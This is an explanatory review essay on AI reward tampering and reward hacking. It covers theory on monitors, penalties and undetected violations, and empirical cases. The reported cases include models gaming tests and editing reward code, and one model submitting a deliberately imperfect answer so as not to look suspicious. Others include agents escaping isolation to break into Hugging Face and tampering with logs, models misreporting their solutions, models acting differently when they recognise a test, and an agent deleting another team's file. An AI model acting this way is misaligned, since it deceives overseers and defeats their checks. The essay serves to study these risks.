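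Risk can deter an agent even if designers add no penalty. When the interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, Cohen answered that once it is nearly certain of maximum reward forever, untried actions become less attractive because they might go wrong. The same reasoning applies to large construction projects. The agent shouldn't build a comet defence that removes a risk of $9\times10^{-7}$ if building it adds a risk of $10^{-6}$. "Always" is therefore too strong, since a rational agent would stop once further projects added as much risk as they removed. But that point could come long after the agent had taken resources that people need, and the agent may see people as one of the greater risks to its reward.

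All of this concerns agents that maximise expected reward. One alternative that Cohen and colleagues discuss is *quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from the better actions in some ordinary range instead of looking for the best one. Such an agent would be unlikely to build a fortress if hardly any action in that range led to one.

### Good behaviour as evidence

If an agent behaves well when tampering would be a bad bet, this says little about what it would do when tampering was a good one. Suppose that developers think a new model is one of three types:

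- with probability 50 percent, it cares about the task;
- with probability 25 percent, it seeks reward over a short horizon;
- with probability 25 percent, it seeks reward over a long horizon.

The developers run the model for 1,000 steps with a test script it can edit and a 1 percent chance per step that any change is discovered. By the earlier comparison, only the second type should tamper, so if the model works honestly, the developers can rule out that type. The probability that the model cares about the task then rises to 67 percent, which makes reward-seeking less likely overall. But the probability that it is a long-horizon reward-seeker, which would wait for a better opportunity to tamper, also rises, from 25 to 33 percent.

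Suppose a model earns 0.5 per step and has a 20 percent chance of taking permanent control. It will work honestly whether it cares about reward or the task. A more capable successor with a 70 percent chance will tamper if it cares about reward, even though its aims are the same. But if the successor is also better at the task and earns 0.9 per step from honest work, a 70 percent chance isn't enough to make tampering worthwhile. A medium-capability agent's record therefore helps predict a stronger agent's behavior only if the stronger one faces a similar choice, and developers may not know whether it does.

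Testing the stronger agent in a situation where it could secure its reward would be dangerous. If it couldn't secure its reward, it might realise this and behave well during the test. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) discuss the possibility that some AI systems cannot be tested safely. They propose mandatory reporting and controls on producing agents that plan over the long term.

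### Rewards and penalties with an imperfect monitor

Developers can also make violations less attractive by penalising those they detect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that gets reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Suppose that accomplishing the mission by breaking the rule pays 1, complying pays 0.6, and a detected violation costs 2. If the monitor detects a violation with probability $d$, breaking the rule pays more when

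$$1 - 2d > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, when } d < 0.2.$$

Baum argues that when tampering earns more reward than doing the task, reward optimisation can favour treating safety rules as obstacles. A coding agent told not to edit the test script could learn from the rule that its developers want the tests to measure how good its code is. If training rewards it for undetected edits, it mainly learns from the rule to hide such edits.

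The same incentive can distort the agent's reasoning, even if the reward never depends directly on it. If the agent persuades itself that a rule doesn't apply, and breaking the rule earns more reward on average than following it would, training makes both the violation and the excuse more likely. Baum warns that separate alignment training may not fix this. An agent that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect the rules only during alignment training.

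Baum's most worrying claim is that more training can make the agent less safe, because the agent may get better at avoiding detection. In the example, if training lowers $d$ from 30 to 10 percent, the expected value of a violation rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The value of compliance stays at 0.6, so the agent now has reason to break the rule. Baum grants that a better monitor helps, but thinks it leaves developers in a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable.

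One reply is that training also makes agents better at honest work. If the reward for compliance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a violation is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 5 percent, so an agent with a 10 percent chance of being caught should comply. Further training therefore makes violations more attractive only if the chance of detection falls faster than honest work improves. This reply is less reassuring for impossible tasks, where training cannot help the agent succeed honestly.

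Developers can also raise the penalty. In the example, compliance is the better choice if the penalty is above 4 when the monitor catches 10 percent of violations, or above 40 when it catches 1 percent. Gans and Holden point out that an AI company, unlike a court, writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. They show that rare random checks can then deter every type of agent in their model, as long as evidence of the violation survives and the agent can't find out in advance when a check will happen.

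False alarms limit this approach. If the monitor also flags honest work with probability $f$, a penalty $P$ deters violations only when

$$P > \frac{0.4}{d-f}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, the penalty has to exceed 8, which leaves honest work worth less than 0.2. If the monitor flags honest work as often as violations, no penalty is large enough. With reward tampering, the penalty also has to reach the agent through the reward process. It won't deter an agent that expects to control that process, because the agent could erase it.

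Hochberg's reanalysis of published training runs gives some evidence that larger penalties reduce cheating. The runs rewarded two language models for passing a visible coding test and kept further tests hidden. In 266 runs, the model also received a penalty when a detector found signs of deception in its internal activity, while another 29 had no penalty. The table shows how often the model's pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on all tests, which was the original study's threshold for classifying a model as deceptive.

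| Size of the penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 |
| 1 | 46 of 86 |
| 3 | 31 of 90 |
| 10 | 13 of 90 |

The share falls from 72 to 14 percent, so an imperfect detector can still help a lot. But even a gap this large doesn't prove that a model cheated deliberately, and the published data omit some combinations of settings. The runs also can't show whether the benefit would last if a much more capable model trained against the same detector.

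A more basic objection to Baum's analysis is that it concerns what training rewards, and actual models may not compare payoffs in this way. One test had found growing reward-seeking in o3, but when vigji (2026) repeated it on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defends analyses like Baum's in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He argues that larger models trained for longer search better for actions that achieve their goals, so he suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This is reasonable if the goal is reward, but being better at searching doesn't give a model that goal.

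*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88 percent of episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence specifying which should take priority, no model cheated or edited the test file in 280 episodes, and the agent reported the conflict in all but one. With that sentence included, putting the agents under more pressure made no difference.

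A simple comparison of reward and risk doesn't explain this well, because the sentence didn't make cheating easier to detect. But it may have changed what the models thought a grader would reward, so the result doesn't rule out reward-seeking. The excuses the models gave without the sentence also resemble the motivated reasoning Baum describes. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and others decided that the rule they were breaking applied only to "the normal case".

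## What language-model agents have done when they could tamper

Researchers have recorded language models cheating many times since 2024. Most of this cheating is gaming, such as looking up the answers to a test. Clear attempts to interfere with the scoring are much rarer, and the researchers who observed them had usually set up several of the five conditions themselves.

### Training models on tasks they can cheat at

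The best-known early experiment is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political opinions, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, with access to code that appeared to compute its reward.

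The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not trained on the series never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

This is reward function tampering, and the model did it without practising it first. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither retraining the model on honest behaviour nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They also warn that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

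The low rate is harder to interpret. A planner that pursued reward, understood the code and expected no penalty should have edited the code nearly every time, but this model left it alone in more than 99.8 percent of trials. The model may rarely have noticed the opportunity, or it may have pursued reward only occasionally. Language models' output is also partly random, so some of the 45 cases could be behavior the model would seldom repeat.

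In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by using programming tasks from Anthropic's own model training, selecting ones a model could cheat at. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on documents describing ways to make tests report success for code that had not passed. Some of these methods interfere with the program that reports the results, which is tampering, while others exploit loose checks, which is gaming.

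The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12 percent of trials. That would interfere with the reward process of later models, but it earned this model nothing at the time. A model that cared about reward in future episodes might have a reason to do it, and so might one that had become hostile to oversight.

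Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the model still learned to cheat. This suggests the wider misbehaviour came less from a desire for reward, which the training should have strengthened either way, than from how the model interpreted its cheating. Højmark and colleagues note that later work found undesirable effects even with this precaution. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

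### The tomato garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted DeepMind's collection of small grid worlds into text and gave them to four language models. In one world, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The observed reward depends on how the plants look, while the intended reward depends on whether they have water. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

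| Model | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models falsified the input to the reward function and so received much more reward than they had earned. This is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it.

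However, the prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. Çağatan and Zhao left out the objective and the reward so that the models couldn't simply recall the expected behaviour in these well-known worlds. A model that hasn't been told what earns reward may use the bucket to find out what it does, or because it mistakes it for part of the task. The experiment therefore can't show that any model chose to tamper to get reward. The scores don't suggest reward maximisation either, since GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available observed reward.

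In another of the worlds, a high score was misleading. One square may shut the agent down, and the agent gets a high intended reward if it doesn't avoid that square. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao argue that unclear instructions are not the main problem. In a grid version of the boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but gets reward for crossing arrows. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its intended reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so unclear instructions seem to explain a good deal of it. Çağatan and Zhao did not repeat this test with the tomatoes.

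They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. This training covered four other worlds but not the tomato garden, so it is evidence about gaming rather than tampering. Before training, the models scored poorly and showed no comparable gap between observed and intended reward. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over a single arrow in the boat race, earning an observed reward of about 22 and an intended reward near 0. In a world where taking a shortcut reduces reward only when a supervisor is present, the largest model earned an observed reward of about 40 and an intended reward of about 25.

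Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying the models find a nearby source of reward so quickly that they never try anything better. Longer memory, more precise credit for individual steps and added randomness did not help, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. For the boat race, a simpler explanation is that even a model that had tried a full lap would have gained very little by switching. In their figures, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's proper laps earned an observed reward of 24, against 22 for stepping back and forth.

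### Finding the answers

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a more sophisticated case. In it, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The model read part of the reward process without changing it, and the scoring still compared its submission with the true answers, so it did not tamper with its reward in the strict sense. But it gained this access on its own, and it understood that people would object to what it had done.

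Anthropic's account doesn't show whether the model was aiming for a high score. A model with that aim could still do best by giving up a few points. Suppose reviewers would throw out a perfect submission 10 percent of the time, but one scoring 0.95 only 1 percent of the time. The perfect submission would score 0.90 on average and the imperfect one 0.94. A reward-seeker would choose the imperfect one, but so would a model that was only trying to finish its task and avoid trouble.

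Models asked to break into a computer system often look for answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most denied it when asked.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could prevent cheating. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating. Most of the cheating was gaming, such as finding a published solution online.

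The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is closer to tampering. In the coding experiment described under condition five, one sentence about priorities stopped the cheating completely. The results probably differ because the coding agents could follow the instruction and still complete the task, while a model that can't break into the target system has no honest way to pass.

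*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents real opportunities to tamper by letting them alter functions that affect the evaluation. Among 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. These figures include lesser offences, such as skipping a verification step, as well as tampering. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one whose additional training was reinforcement learning produced substantially more exploits.

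### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is the closest known case to real tampering that nobody had set up as an experiment. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. The best model in the benchmark's original paper solved 157 of the 898 tasks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

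OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to reveal their full abilities. As early as May, agents had found a way to pass messages to each other through an internal system for storing software. In July, they used a previously unknown flaw in that system to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to look for solutions.

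METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

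Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents also developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and while doing so tried to tamper with logs. Using the stolen solutions is gaming, but falsifying the logs would be reward-function input tampering if the scorer relied on them.

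OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which could describe agents that wanted a passing score or agents that wanted to solve the problems. The days they spent working on the scorer are better evidence that they wanted the score, because a faked result that the scorer accepts is useless to an agent that wants to build a working attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* likewise reports that the investigators thought the motive was to find out how the scorer worked.

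But an agent can pursue a passing score because it thinks it was told to pass. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, defends roughly this reading in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He denies that the agent had gone rogue, even though it cheated: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The score also came from an evaluation meant to measure ability, so forging it would not have affected the models' weights unless OpenAI used the results for training. If it didn't, either the agents didn't know that a forged score would leave their weights unchanged, or they weren't seeking training reward.

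Huckins (2026) reports in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. A model that completed a task after using the message board in May became more likely to join a new board later. The models also became more likely during training to probe their surroundings for weaknesses. They had thus learned by trial and error that probing is useful, but training could not have taught them the details of a flaw that nobody knew about, so they had to work those out themselves.

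According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so the transcripts are not fully reliable evidence about motives. The agents also had unusual access, and OpenAI reports that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

A shared message board matters because cheating spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, all of which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

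Imitation probably explains much of the spread, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A reward-seeker should copy an accepted cheat, which shows that the method works and goes unpunished, but a rejected one should deter it. The first figure may also have an innocent explanation, since an agent told that passing the visible tests is enough might take that as the definition of its task.

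### The cases and the five conditions

In the table, "supplied" means the researchers or the company provided the condition, and "present" means the agent met it without such help.

| Case | Kind of behaviour | Acts for reward | Sees the signal as changeable | Can discover a way | Has access and skill | Gains more than from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that computes reward (Denison and colleagues) | Tampering | Encouraged by training, not shown | Supplied: the code was in view | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied, if the model took the code to be real |
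| Anthropic's coding tasks (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Both | Encouraged by training, not shown | Supplied by documents | Supplied by documents, then practice | Supplied | Supplied |
| Tomato garden (Çağatan and Zhao) | Tampering | Missing: prompts left out the reward | Not shown | Possible by chance | Supplied | Supplied, but not disclosed |
| Answers found by Claude Mythos | Gaming | Unclear | Unclear | Present | Present | Probably present |
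| Break-in at Hugging Face | Gaming and attempted tampering | Probably for a passing score, reason unclear | Present | Present, partly through training | Present, with some safeguards off | Probably present on the hardest tasks |
| Shared records (Vaid) | Gaming | Unclear | Not tested | Often supplied by a teammate's cheat | Supplied | Supplied where the cheat was accepted |

The evidence is strongest on whether agents have the access and skill to tamper. In 2024, researchers had to give the model access to the reward code, but two years later agents were getting out of isolated environments on their own. The evidence is weakest on whether the agents acted to get reward. The study that changed models' beliefs about their graders is better evidence on that point, but it gave the models no opportunity to tamper.

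None of these accounts describes an agent trying to keep permanent control of its reward. The tampering was local and reversible, as one would expect from agents that care about their current task. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the long-horizon agents in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, which would avoid tampering that people could easily undo.

### How strong the evidence is

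In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues judge both reward hacking and loss of control to be "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of either risk. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behaviour, and had results that would carry over to other settings. Only two studies concerned reward hacking: *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* and a 2025 study of specification gaming in reasoning models. Both pointed towards the risk, but the reviewers had reservations about each.

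Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They acknowledge that this makes the modest verdict more informative, because even a selection that favoured alarming results did not support a stronger one. But as with situational awareness, the verdict is weak evidence about the newest models.

The main question the two studies leave open is whether models would tamper in natural conditions, without special training or prompting. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence on this than either study because no researcher designed it to provoke cheating. But it still happened inside a test, and we can learn less about motives from it than from a controlled experiment.

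### Newer models that cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for the Claude and Grok models and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA.

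| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Tampering can't be more common than cheating as a whole, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have tampered in fewer than one run in a hundred. This is evidence against the idea that a capable model will tamper whenever it can.

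But the rates depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran both Claude models on a different benchmark, still in development. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, whereas Gray Swan had given the two models the same score.

### Better aims or better judgement

A low rate of cheating has at least two possible explanations. The model may have better aims, so that it tries to do the task as its developers intended. Or it may be better at predicting what its developers penalise, and cheat only where it expects to avoid a penalty. Either kind of model will behave well in a test that it recognises as a test.

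Training can produce either kind of model. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, so Baum expects such training to favour violations that go unnoticed. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of runs and developers detect four fifths of those cases, giving a measured rate of 8 percent. If training removes 95 percent of the detectable cheating and none of the rest, the measured rate falls to 0.4 percent, but the true rate falls only to 2.4 percent.

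Højmark and colleagues share Baum's concern that a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in its safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw this happen when they gave their cheating model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Changing what the model believes about being observed can tell the explanations apart. In an environment built to tempt agents into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated only slightly less, with its rate falling from 57 to 53 percent.

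A model that no longer tended to cheat would not need the reminder. Fable 5.2 also falsely described some of its solutions, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it of cheating. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a task from another benchmark, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

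peralice calls these results very tentative, and the drop from 34 to 7 percent has a more favourable interpretation. The added line may have told the model that its conduct mattered as well as its result. An agent with good aims that was unsure whether a shortcut was allowed might reasonably become more careful. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which could mean that its aims had improved or that it had become better at recognising traps.

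Models can also recognize tests designed to expose reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a coding task in which the grader and the users preferred different styles. In one transcript, the model identified the conflict as a test and submitted code in the users' style. Someone who saw only the code would have concluded that the model puts users first.
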